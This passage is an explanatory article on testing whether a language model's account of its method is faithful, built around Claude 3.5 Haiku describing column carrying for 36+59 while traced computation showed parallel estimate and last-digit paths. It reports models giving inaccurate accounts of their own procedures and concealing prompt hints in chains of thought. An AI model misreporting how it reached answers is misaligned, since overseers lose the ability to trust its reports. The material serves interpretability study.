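# Testing whether a language model used the method it says it used, when either method gives the same answer

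## A right answer with a wrong account of how it was reached

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When asked how it found an answer, a model will usually describe some steps. Those steps may have little to do with what the program did, even when the answer is right. Checking the answer can't reveal the mismatch if the described steps would have produced the same answer. Researchers have therefore devised other tests, and have tried many of them on simple arithmetic.

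*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes such a case. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, which is the method most people learn at school. But when the researchers traced the computation behind the 95, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit, which combined to give the answer. They found the same parts at work whether they traced the sum on its own or inside the dialogue, so the mismatch applies to the answer the model was explaining.

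### How a model produces an answer, and then an explanation

A model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Inside the model, each token position has a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these lists. Attention moves information between positions, and other parts of the stack process each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass, which ends with a prediction of the next token. The model appends a token, runs another pass on the longer text, and repeats.

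Haiku had already written 95 when it began its explanation. Every word about carrying came from later passes, which could use both the question and the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees that this later computation uses whatever drove the earlier one. The later passes could build a plausible story from the answer alone.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can read its activations and overwrite them. Probing means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from the activations. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a column in a sum receives a carried 1. Intervening means changing activations partway through a forward pass and observing the output. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in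 language models* (2026), Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers 8, but when researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

### Reports, procedures and faithfulness

A *procedure report* is a model's statement, in words, of the steps it took to reach an answer. The *claimed procedure* is the method the report describes (in Haiku's case, column addition with a carry), and the *actual procedure* is the method the model's internal computation carries out on that input. A report is *faithful* if it correctly describes the actual procedure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a similar definition from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, which defines faithfulness as an explanation's alignment with the model's true reasoning process.

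Whether a model's report is faithful is separate from whether its answer is right. Suppose a model forgets the carry, answers 85, and reports that it added each column and kept only the last digit. That report is faithful although the sum is wrong, whereas Haiku gave an unfaithful report of how it reached a correct sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, uses "faithful" to cover both, counting written reasoning as faithful only if it is procedurally sound, causally relevant to the answer and complete. That is a sensible standard for a doctor deciding whether to rely on a model. For finding out which method ran, the narrower sense works better because it doesn't depend on whether the method was any good.

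The timing of the report also matters. Haiku wrote its explanation after answering, so the explanation is an *after-the-fact report* and cannot have helped produce the 95. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer and can read while producing that answer. Dalton gave models the same kind of addition problem under two prompts, one asking for only the answer and one asking for the steps first. Under the second prompt, if the model writes down a carried 1, that 1 becomes part of the input to every later pass, and the model may use it. A sentence about carrying could therefore be true in a chain of thought even if the same sentence would be false in an after-the-fact report.

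A chain of thought and an after-the-fact report need different tests. A researcher can alter a written step in a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Altering a report written after the answer can't change that answer, so the evidence has to come from the model's activations or from how it behaves on other inputs.

A model may have settled on its answer before it writes the first step, even though the steps appear before the answer on the page. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude worked out a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. But when Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and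 the researchers could find no trace of it.

### Incomplete, coarse, or a lie?

No verbal description could list every operation in a network, and some critics of model explanations mistake omissions for errors. Zaman and Srivastava argue this from experiments in which the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The model switches to the hinted answer, often without mentioning the hint in its chain of thought. A common test counts every such chain as unfaithful, and at least 80 percent of the chains failed it in every setting tested.

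Zaman and Srivastava then drew many samples for each question. With the professor hint, the small Google model gemma-3-4b-it had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in sixteen tries. The two other models stayed below 50 percent, and when the hint was black squares or a metadata tag, extra tries made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the professor result as a sign of compression. In their view, a short narrative cannot hold everything a distributed computation does, so a sample may omit the hint without misdescribing the rest. This reading is a little generous, because a mention in the ninth sample doesn't explain why the first eight lacked one, but they are right to distinguish omitting the hint from misdescribing the rest.

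If Haiku had replied that the sum had to end in 5 because 6 and 9 make 15, its explanation would have been true but incomplete, since it would have left out the estimate of size. Its actual reply includes a carry into the tens column, which the traced computation gives no reason to believe happened. Adding more detail to the reply would not make that step true.

A better defence is that the report describes the computation at a coarser level. Computer scientists move between levels of description all the time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general recipe for training neural networks. The Adam algorithm is a more specific version of it, and any working copy of Adam has to fix further details, such as the step size at each update. All of these descriptions can be true of one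 program. Perhaps "I carried the 1" is likewise a loose but true summary of what the two paths do.

Geiger and colleagues supply a way to decide. A coarse description is true of a system if it ignores detail in a causally consistent way. Each variable in the description must correspond to some part of the system, and changing that part must have the effect that the description predicts for changing the variable. Write *L* for the detailed system, *H* for the coarse description, *i* for an intervention on *L*, *ω(i)* for the matching intervention on *H*, and *τ* for the translation from states of *L* into states of *H*. The condition is then

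$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention that the translation covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as intervening on the coarse model directly. Their worked example is a network of thirteen variables, built from matrix multiplications, that implements a circuit of just three logic gates. It does so because each gate corresponds to a single unit or a pair of units that behaves, under intervention, as the gate would.

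By this standard, "I added the two numbers" is easy to defend. Haiku's report is harder to defend because it includes a carry. For the report to be true even coarsely, some part of the network has to act as the carry, so that switching it from 1 to 0 would make the model answer 85. Nothing in the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe obviously does this, though it would take an intervention to be sure.

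On the traditional definition of lying, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Haiku lied only if it believed its account was false and intended the person it was addressing to believe it. Sincerely repeating a falsehood isn't lying, and neither is leaving something out. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, applies the same idea to separate lies from hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce without believing them to be false. It establishes what a model believes, checks that the belief is consistent, and compares it with what the model states.

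Calling a model's false report of its method dishonest would require evidence that the model had a more accurate view of that method. The exchange about 36+59 contains no sign of one, and Anthropic concluded that Claude seems to be unaware of the strategies it uses. Whether or not the report was dishonest, the computation did not include the carry Claude described.

### "How did you get that?" as a request for reasons

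Haiku's reply was perfectly good if "How did you get that?" is read as "How does one get that?", which it can mean. A teacher who asks it often just wants to see that the pupil can show why the answer is right. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) makes a more general argument that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense", which a model can supply, rather than a list of activations. Choi adds that humans don't explain their remarks by reporting on their neurons either.

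On this reading, the arithmetic in the reply is correct, but the first-person past tense makes a false claim about what the model did. A reply that began "you can add the ones first" would have justified 95 equally well without claiming anything about how the model reached it. Choi's standard for a correct justification, that it be consistent with the structure of the domain, also can't be used to tell one method from another, since counting up 59 times from 36 would meet it too.

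Choi's contrast also skips a level between reasons and neurons. Someone might add 36 and 59 by carrying, or by adding 60 and subtracting 1. Asking which they did is an ordinary question about method, and people at least think they can answer it. It is unclear whether Haiku understood the question that way, because the researchers' follow-up was only six words long. In a stricter version, they would ask for the steps the model itself carried out and state that a general method for adding does not count as an answer.

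### Why the calculation and the explanation come apart

Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain its answers by imitating the explanations people wrote in its training text, which for addition mostly describe carrying. It learns to calculate separately, as training adjusts its internal settings to make the right next token more likely without specifying a method. Combining an estimate of the sum's size with an exact last digit works as well as carrying, provided the answers come out right. Training doesn't compare the explanation with the computation, so an explanation that resembles human writing fits the training text whichever method the model uses.

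Anthropic's 2026 work suggests a further reason why a model may give a wrong account of its method. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns that Claude can readily put into words. This set holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and well-practised skills mostly run outside it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this set, Claude named the language of a Spanish passage as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If short sums are a similarly practised skill, Claude may not have access to the method behind them when it explains itself. That is a guess, and the set can include arithmetic. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in it. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a given report draws on the computation it describes.

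### Who relies on procedure reports

Eftekharizadeh lists three uses for self-explanations: debugging a model's behaviour, judging whether its stated reasons are its real ones, and giving users a justification that they will read and trust. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting the model. The count was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning mentions no obstacles, so engineers who read it look for the wrong fault.

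Some developers want to base oversight on such reports, which are useful only if they are true. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. These reports matter most when the final output still looks correct.

Researchers disagree about how much the method matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that it is more productive to talk about what models can do, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants right answers for the right reasons, because trust depends on it. For a single sum, Bubeck's position is stronger, since 95 is correct however the model got there. The method matters more for sums that nobody has checked. Someone who believes that Haiku carries will expect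 it to add twenty-digit numbers by the same steps as two-digit ones, and will expect any errors to come from dropped carries. Neither expectation is justified if the model instead estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit separately.

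## What answers alone cannot show

Even if Haiku correctly added all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, its answers would be no evidence that it carries digits when another method would also get every sum right.

### Why more right answers do not help

Let *C* be the hypothesis that the model carries, *R* the hypothesis that it uses a rival method, and *D* the answers it has given. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of data, gives the odds between the two hypotheses:

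$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid R)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before anyone saw the answers. The middle one, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the answers are under each hypothesis. Both methods give 95 for 36 + 59, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of every other right answer. Someone who initially thought the model was three times as likely to carry as to use the rival method should still think so after 8,100 right answers.

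Right answers count against methods that would have got some sums wrong. A method that ignores carries gives 85 for 36 + 59, so an answer of 95 is strong evidence against it. But when several methods give the right answers, the answers alone can't show which one the model used.

The argument also covers a model that makes mistakes, if both methods would make the same mistakes equally often. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, applies it to psychologists' theories of human arithmetic. A theory that reproduces a person's performance has to reproduce the errors too, so the errors can't favour it over another theory that does the same. But it is a strong assumption that both methods would make the same mistakes. Two methods that agree when they run perfectly may produce different errors when they fail, and then wrong answers are evidence of which one the model used.

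Buller thinks simplicity is a poor guide to what a brain does, which is a reason for caution about judging between the methods by simplicity or familiarity when the answers don't change the odds. Most people judging that way would bet on carrying. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, in which people saw a list of up to six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, but whether the digit came early or late made no difference. Apparently they scanned to the end of the list even after finding the digit, which is an inefficient way to search.

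Whether further testing could ever help depends on how far the agreement between two methods extends. Buller discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. After five inputs, anyone would guess that it just returns its input. The sixth rules that out, and a rule that fits all six is

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n$$

because the product is zero for the first five. Now replace the final *n* with 2*n* − *n*. The computer has an extra step to perform, but no input will ever separate the new rule from the old one.

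Both situations arise in addition. A stored table of the 8,100 two-digit sums gives the same answers as carrying for all of them, but it has no entry for 123 + 456, so a longer sum would distinguish the two methods. Rounding one number up to a multiple of ten and subtracting the difference afterwards gives the same answer as carrying for every sum. Answers can distinguish such a pair only on an input where the two methods would produce different errors.

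### The same function by different algorithms

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which one can explain a device such as a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the device computes, in this case addition, and why. The middle level covers how it represents numbers and what algorithm it applies to them. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits and carry, but Marr points out that several algorithms are often possible even for a single representation. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register with different machinery.

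Haiku's answer of 95 is evidence about Marr's top level, while its report is a claim about the middle level. *Mind, Body, World* (Dawson, 2013) explains the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms for this difference. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Buller's version of strong equivalence requires that each intermediate state of one procedure match exactly one state of the other, and that the matching states follow one another in the same way. Dawson's version is too strict for judging a report of a procedure, because nobody expects Haiku to have the same basic operations as a schoolchild. For the report to be accurate, though, the steps Haiku described must correspond to steps it took.

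Buller argues that the *n* and 2*n* − *n* rules make incompatible claims about the states the computer passes through, so it makes no sense to accept both as true explanations. The philosopher Owen Flanagan held roughly that both are good enough if they fit equally well. Buller's argument seems right, and it also shows that those states are where to look for evidence of which rule the computer used.

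Dawson lists three kinds of evidence about an algorithm that go beyond whether the answers match: the intermediate steps, the relative difficulty of different problems, and the errors. Psychologists usually measure difficulty by timing responses. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, gives the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast. Explaining that pattern requires describing the calculator's method. Timing is less useful for a one-word answer from a language model, because a forward pass runs through the same stack of layers whether the problem is easy or hard.

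To find the intermediate steps, psychologists have often asked people to think aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded someone working for twenty minutes on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. As Dawson recounts, they wrote a program of 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the steps they extracted from the recording. This approach uses the spoken account as evidence of the method, so it can't settle whether Haiku carried, because Haiku's account is itself in doubt.

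### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for different algorithms in small neural networks that had all learned the same task from the same data. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 makes 2, but the networks learned to add on a clock with 59 hours.

Both algorithms begin by placing each number at a point on a circle. In the *Clock* algorithm, the network adds the two angles and reads off the answer at the resulting angle, much as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In the *Pizza* algorithm, the network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All the pairs that add to a given answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint lies on, or which slice of the pizza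 it falls in. Adding angles requires multiplying quantities from the two inputs, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily.

A network gives every candidate answer *c* a score and picks the highest. For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms produce these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

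where *w* sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. Both scores peak at the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two points move apart on the circle, and it reaches zero when they are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard. The Pizza network made up for this by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent when the researchers left it one circle and 91.4 percent when they left it three.

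Zhong and colleagues used the scores to tell the networks apart. In one network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they isolated its circles one at a time, that formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. Another network showed little of this dependence, and they classed it as a Clock. Scores are outputs too, so a tester who records only the top answer may miss evidence available without looking inside the network.

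McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these networks use two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure, in which the network narrows down the sum in several independent ways and picks the answer that fits all of them. An exact version of this procedure could identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

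In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc of midpoints in both the supposed Clocks and the supposed Pizzas.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the original pair is a weaker example than it seemed. But their results still contain a difference that a procedure report could get wrong. Networks that received the two numbers side by side kept the two positions separate in a layer where the other networks had already merged them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as one family because the merged form is a simplified projection of the separate one. Yet the statement "I began by averaging the two positions" would fit the networks that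 had merged the positions and not those that kept them separate. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes it, and each report has its own level of detail, such as the mention of a carry in Haiku's.

### What a look inside is worth

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, extend the likelihood-ratio argument into a general account of which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and at what cost. Their central quantity is the information distance, *D*\*. Roughly, it is the amount of evidence that each trial provides, on average, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false:

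$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'}\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\parallel P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here *θ* is the actual mechanism, and *θ′* stands for any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each *a* is a type of trial, and *w* is the share of trials of each type. The experimenter chooses *w* to learn as much as possible. The KL term is the average log-likelihood ratio between *θ* and *θ′* in one trial when *θ* is the true mechanism. It is zero when each result has the same probability under both mechanisms.

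Suppose an experimenter wants to keep the chance of wrongly asserting a claim below some level *α*, such as 5 percent. If *D*\* is zero, He and colleagues prove that any test which meets this standard will assert the claim at most 5 percent of the time even when it is true, however many trials the experimenter runs. If *D*\* is above zero, a test that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

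$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. At the 5 percent level the logarithm is about 3, so a *D*\* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials, and a *D*\* of 0.0001 means at least 30,000. For the claim that Haiku carries, an experiment that records only answers has a *D*\* of zero if some rival always gives the same ones.

He and colleagues built two networks that produce the same output by different methods. Each has four units that are either on or off. In one network, every unit reads the other three and tends to switch on when an odd number of them are on. In the other, the units form a chain, and each copies the one before it with occasional errors. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the networks behave identically, so no number of trials can distinguish them. Recording a single unit between input and output gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right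 network in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

The two networks match only at that delay, and He and colleagues note that for each equivalence they constructed, some other recording or intervention breaks it. Some internal recordings also fail to distinguish mechanisms. In a five-unit network with two units hidden, even unlimited recordings of the other three revealed only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, so quite different mechanisms looked the same. Directly setting one of the hidden units was enough to distinguish them.

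He and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. In one task, the model had to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, then John handed a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. All ten runs were 91 to 99 percent accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that determined the answer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. The search used interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's activations with those from another prompt. A set counted if replacing its output switched the model to the other prompt's answer more than 90 percent of the time.

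One head was enough in two of the runs. Four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five. The most influential single head switched the answer on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run, but in another run the most influential head switched it on only 23.6 percent.

These differences don't prove that the runs use different algorithms. Three heads in one run may share a job that a single head does in another, which Marr would call a difference in implementation. The runs also didn't behave identically, since models with similar accuracy can fail on different prompts. But the result does show that nobody could infer from the accuracy which components produced the answers, or how many.

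Evidence from inside a model also needs enough trials. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they asserted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16 percent of the time. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap requires four times as many trials.

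### What Haiku's report predicts

To test Haiku's report, a researcher has to work out what else would be true if it were correct. Write the two numbers' tens digits as *a*₁ and *b*₁ and their ones digits as *a*₀ and *b*₀. The report then describes four quantities:

- Ones sum: *S* = *a*₀ + *b*₀, which is 6 + 9 = 15.
- Carry: *K* = 1 if *S* is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Here it is 1.
- Ones digit: *U* = the last digit of *S*, which is 5.
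- Tens sum: *T* = *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *K*, which is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

The answer is 10*T* + *U*. Together these equations form a causal model, because each one specifies how a quantity would change if the quantities it depends on changed. The tens digits have no effect on *U*, and the ones digits affect *T* only through the carry. The report doesn't specify when the steps happen, so it would still be true of a network that added 3 and 5 early and added the carry later.

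The rival method is based on the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. A simplified version gives definite predictions. It rounds each number to the nearest five and adds the results to get an estimate, then works out the last digit from the two ones digits. The answer is the number closest to the estimate that has that last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate is 35 + 60 = 95, which is already correct. For 37 + 59, the estimate is also 95, but the last digit must be 6, so the answer is 96.

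This method is right for every pair of whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest five moves each number by at most 2, so the estimate is never off by more than 4, while numbers that share a last digit are at least 10 apart. The fives are only for convenience, since any estimate within 5 of the true sum would do. A network could also combine rough sizes directly, much as one lays two sticks end to end, without adding digits at all. Carrying and this rival are therefore answer-equivalent on every sum, but they differ in other ways:

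| For 36 + 59 | Carrying | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Values on the way to the answer | Ones sum 15, carry 1, ones digit 5, tens sum 9 | Estimate near 95, last digit 5 |
| What the final 5 depends on | The 6 and the 9 | The 6 and the 9 |
| What the final 9 depends on | The 3, the 5 and the carry | The estimate and the last digit |
| Change the ones sum from 15 to 5 and nothing else | 85 | 95 |
| Change the carry from 1 to 0 | 85 | No carry to change |
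| Lower the estimate by 10 | No estimate to change | 85 |
| A typical error | A dropped carry gives 85 | An estimate off by more than 5 gives 85 or 105 |
| Where such errors occur | Only where the ones add up to 10 or more | On any sum, and more often if large numbers make the estimate less precise |

Some of these predictions don't help distinguish the two methods. Both methods compute the final 5 from the same digits, so finding a 5 inside the model is no evidence for either. A dropped carry and a poor estimate can both produce an answer of 85, so a tester needs the pattern of errors over many sums. Changing the ones sum from 15 to 5 is a much better test, because it keeps the last digit the same and removes only the carry.

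Finding a carry of 1 inside the model would be weaker evidence for the report than it appears. The carry follows from the digits, so it may be readable from the activations even if the model never uses it to reach the answer. Even if the evidence favoured carrying over this one rival, it would not establish that the model carried, because a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses included in it. A model that added 60 to 36 and then subtracted 1 would also answer 95, and the intermediate value to look for would be 96.

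## Inputs on which the two procedures would fail differently

A tester who sees only the answers can't tell from most sums whether a model carried digits or used a rival method that also gets them right. The tester needs a *discriminating input*, one on which the claimed procedure and a rival would give different answers or different errors.

### How to build a discriminating input

The tester writes down both procedures in enough detail to run them by hand, then looks for a step where one uses information that the other ignores. The tester chooses inputs on which that information determines the answer, and matches each with a control input that is otherwise equally hard but on which the two procedures agree. Without these controls, a drop in accuracy might only reflect harder inputs, which in arithmetic, for example, could mean larger numbers or more awkward digits.

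In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested an alternative to carrying that arises from the order in which models write digits. People adding on paper start with the ones, but a model writes the leftmost digit first. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, it must already have worked out whether the hundreds column receives a carry. The full carry procedure starts from the right. The ones add up to 12, so 1 is carried to the tens, which then add up to 10, so 1 is carried to the hundreds.

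A shorter method works out the carry into the hundreds from the tens digits alone. If they add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there always is. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the ones digits, which this method doesn't use, so its result is a guess.

In 147 + 251 = 398 and 147 + 255 = 402, the numbers being added have the same hundreds and tens digits, and the tens digits add up to 9. A model that carries has a basis for starting the first answer with 3 and the second with 4, but a model that looks one digit ahead has no basis for starting them differently.

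Unlike answers to ordinary sums, answers to these sums change the odds between the two methods. Suppose one-digit lookahead gets the first digit wrong on half of these sums, and carrying gets it wrong on one in a hundred. Each wrong first digit then favours lookahead by 50 to 1, and each correct one favours carrying by about 2 to 1.

### Where two models went wrong

Baeumel and colleagues tested three small open models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write numbers one digit at a time, while Llama-3-8B can write three digits as a single token. The researchers made five sets of 100 three-digit sums that differed in where carries arose, and recorded how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

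| Type of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens digits don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones that stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry straight from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, carry passes through | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |

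The fourth row is the most informative. A model that carried but sometimes dropped a carry would get some hundreds digits wrong in the third and last rows, where a carry reaches the hundreds, but not in the fourth, where sums such as 256 + 142 need no carrying. Mistral got the hundreds digit wrong in 29 of the 100 sums in the fourth row and in none of the sums in the first three. Neither dropped carries nor a general weakness at addition can explain this pattern.

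The results don't fit pure one-digit lookahead either. A model that ignored the ones digits would treat 147 + 251 and 147 + 255 alike. Any bias toward 3 as the first digit would help it on the first sum exactly as much as it hurt on the second, so it would average 50 percent over the two. Averaged over the last two rows, Mistral scored 74 percent and Gemma 83.5 percent. The two sets don't consist of matched pairs like this one, but averages so far above half suggest that the ones digits had some influence. The scores are consistent with Mistral guessing on about half of these sums and Gemma on about a third, and both working out the carry correctly on the rest.

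This also affects the study's headline prediction. Two digits can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only a 9 forces a guess. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predicted that the first digit would be right in

$$\frac{18\times 1+1\times 0.5}{19}=97.4\%$$

of two-number sums. On 5,000 random sums, Gemma scored 97.1 percent and Mistral 94.6 percent. With one solved example in the prompt, they scored 98.0 and 97.5 percent. The match looks very close, but the formula treats all 19 values as equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, so a model that always guessed on such sums would be right about 95 percent of the time. The formula assumes too few hard sums and too many failures on each, and the two errors nearly cancel. The comparison between the five sets is much better evidence.

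### Could a rough estimate explain the same errors?

When the tens digits of a sum add up to 9, the answer lies close to a multiple of 100. A model that estimated the size of the answer might also confuse 398 with something just over 400. This matters because the method traced in Haiku includes such an estimate.

A better pair of sums, 147 + 251 and 149 + 249, can separate these explanations. Both make 398. In the second sum, the tens digits add up to 8, so one-digit lookahead settles the hundreds digit even though the ones digits produce a carry. An error in estimating size should be about as likely for either sum, while one-digit lookahead should cause errors only in the first.

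The published results already favour lookahead on this point. In the set where a carry from the ones stops at the tens, the tens digits should add up to 8 in about a fifth of the sums, if the digits were otherwise random. Those answers end in 90 to 98, nearly the same range as in the fourth row. If closeness to a multiple of 100 had caused the errors, Mistral should have missed about six of these sums, but it missed none.

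### Sums of more than two numbers

Adding more numbers allows larger carries, so there are more cases that one-digit lookahead can't settle. Let *t* be the total of the digits in the next column when adding *k* numbers. The guessed carry is then one of two values, chosen at random:

$$c\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t+m}{10}\right\rfloor\right\},\qquad m=\left\lfloor\frac{9k}{10}\right\rfloor$$

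The brackets mean rounding down, and *m* is the largest carry the method allows for. With two numbers, *m* is 1, and the two values differ only when *t* is 9. With four numbers, *m* is 3, and they differ when *t* is 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for instance, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3.

For the first digit of the answer, without a solved example in the prompt, the predictions and results were:

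| Numbers added | Predicted | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 83.4% | 79.2% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 15.8% | 43.6% |

The decline is weaker evidence for lookahead than the five sets are, because almost any imperfect method would do worse with more numbers. The last digit of a sum receives no carry, so limited lookahead can't make it wrong. But on sums of four numbers, Gemma got the last digit right only 58 percent of the time and Mistral 64 percent, so something besides carries also caused errors. Baeumel and colleagues treat their prediction as an upper limit and suspect that the models saw few long sums in training, which may account for some of the shortfall.

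Llama-3 got the hundreds digit right on every three-digit sum in both hard sets. It writes all three digits in one token, so Baeumel and colleagues also gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In these, the thousands digit is in the first token but depends on columns in the second. Llama-3 did well when a carry came directly from the hundreds, but its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when the carry began in the tens and passed through hundreds digits that added up to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Llama-3 uses the same one-digit lookahead. However, their six-digit test had no sums like 256 + 142, where a column adds up to 9 but there is no carry. Without such sums, it is hard to distinguish a model that looks one digit ahead from one that carries but sometimes loses a carry over several columns.

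These results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger ones look further ahead. They didn't ask the models to describe how they did the addition. If Mistral had reported carrying in the usual way, its errors on sums without a carry would have been good evidence against that report, at least for sums of this kind.

### Solution times and people's own reports

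Psychologists have long had to decide whether to believe people's accounts of how they did arithmetic. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) gave second graders problems of the form *A* + *B* − *B*, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel and say 18. Both methods give the same answer, but the shortcut is much quicker.

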